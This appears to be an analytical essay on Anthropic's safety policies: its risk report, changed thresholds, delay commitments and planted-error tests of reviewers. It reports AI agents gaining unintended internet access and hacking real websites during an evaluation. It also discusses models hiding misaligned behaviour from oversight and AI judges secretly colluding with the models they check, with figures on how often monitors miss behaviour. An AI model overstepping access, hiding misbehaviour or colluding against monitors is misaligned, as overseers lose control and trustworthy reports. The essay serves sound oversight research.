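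In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed but finds several of its arguments weak. Anthropic's section on misalignment covers only present models, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and he would like forecasts of the risk from future ones. He also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. He writes that AI agents had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later large-scale review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

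That episode is evidence about the whole system of oversight. It doesn't show that a person read the records and approved them, since it could equally mean that nobody looked. A known-answer test would reveal that problem only if the company planted such incidents in its ordinary logs and counted how many anyone found.

The blogger's figures for Model 2 also show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of capability score. On a general index, the model was 1.5 points ahead, which he estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If the company plotted its past measurements of reviewers' $f$ against the general index, it would expect little change with Model 2, but if it plotted them against the research score, it could expect a large rise.

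Anthropic has given investors a related warning. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026), the company's stock market filing describes how models used in coding, research and safety evaluations could hide misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is little evidence of how likely the problem is.

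### Why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance

Anthropic used to specify more of its tests in advance. In October 2024, it replaced prespecified evaluations with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger precautions too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are also a serious objection to stating in advance when human evaluation will stop working.

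Anthropic gave up a sixfold safety margin in its testing because it thought the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It had already found that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below.

The objection is strongest for tests of dangerous abilities, where researchers may not know what to look for until a model can do it. A test of reviewers is easier to keep stable, because the developer can replace every experiment in it and still measure the share of flawed experiments that people approve. The safety margin is harder to defend, since nobody knows how steadily $f$ rises. But a developer can publish its estimate and correct it after each model, and outsiders would learn more from that than from a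 promise to stay "sufficiently far" from the limit.

Changes to a threshold's definition are also a problem. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits the idea has been difficult to put into practice. The July version took effect a week before the date the August risk report covers. The changes may well have improved the threshold, but the policy requires only that the board approve a revision, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and that the company publish it by the day it takes effect. The blogger thezvi now expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it even then, because a company in a hurry will always find reasons not to count a crossing.

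### When a company would delay a model

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

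If Anthropic's reviewers failed a known-answer test while a careless competitor was one month behind, neither commitment would apply. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to. It reasons that if careful developers stop and others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky adds that the policy had always allowed for this, since earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones.

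The competitive argument is a reason for a company not to promise that it will halt regardless of what others do. It is a weaker reason not to promise less drastic responses, which a company could carry out while continuing to compete.

Williams and Freund list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules that built on voluntary safety plans. But a company may meet its legal duties in other documents. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which has its own definition of catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. Someone checking whether a developer is legally required to forecast or test its human evaluation would need to read the law and any compliance framework as well as the safety plan.

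### Tests that could be turned on reviewers

Both companies have ideas for testing overseers that they could also use to test their own staff. Shah and colleagues worry that an AI judge might secretly cooperate with the model it is judging. They suggest making small changes to real records so that each contains a failure, then checking whether the judge reports it. The judge must not be able to tell the altered records from unaltered ones. This is a known-answer test with planted errors, and people could judge the same records.

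Human reviewers would need to meet a different standard from AI judges. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad behaviour survives only if an AI judge lets it through almost every time. If the judge reports it half the time, the chance that five repetitions all escape is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. Catching half of all instances is therefore good enough for a repeated behaviour, but far too weak for a reviewer checking for a single act that does irreversible harm.

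Anthropic has set a goal for its internal testers to become better at finding possible jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting them. The company could make a similar comparison for research by asking outside specialists to look for flaws in experiments that its own reviewers had approved.

A weak internal team can pass a comparison like this if the outside testers are weaker. Suppose a model has 100 jailbreaks, of which the internal testers find 30 and the outsiders 25. The company has met its goal, but even if the two groups found entirely different ones, 45 remain undiscovered. To estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered in approved experiments, the company would have to plant some of its own and count how many both groups miss.
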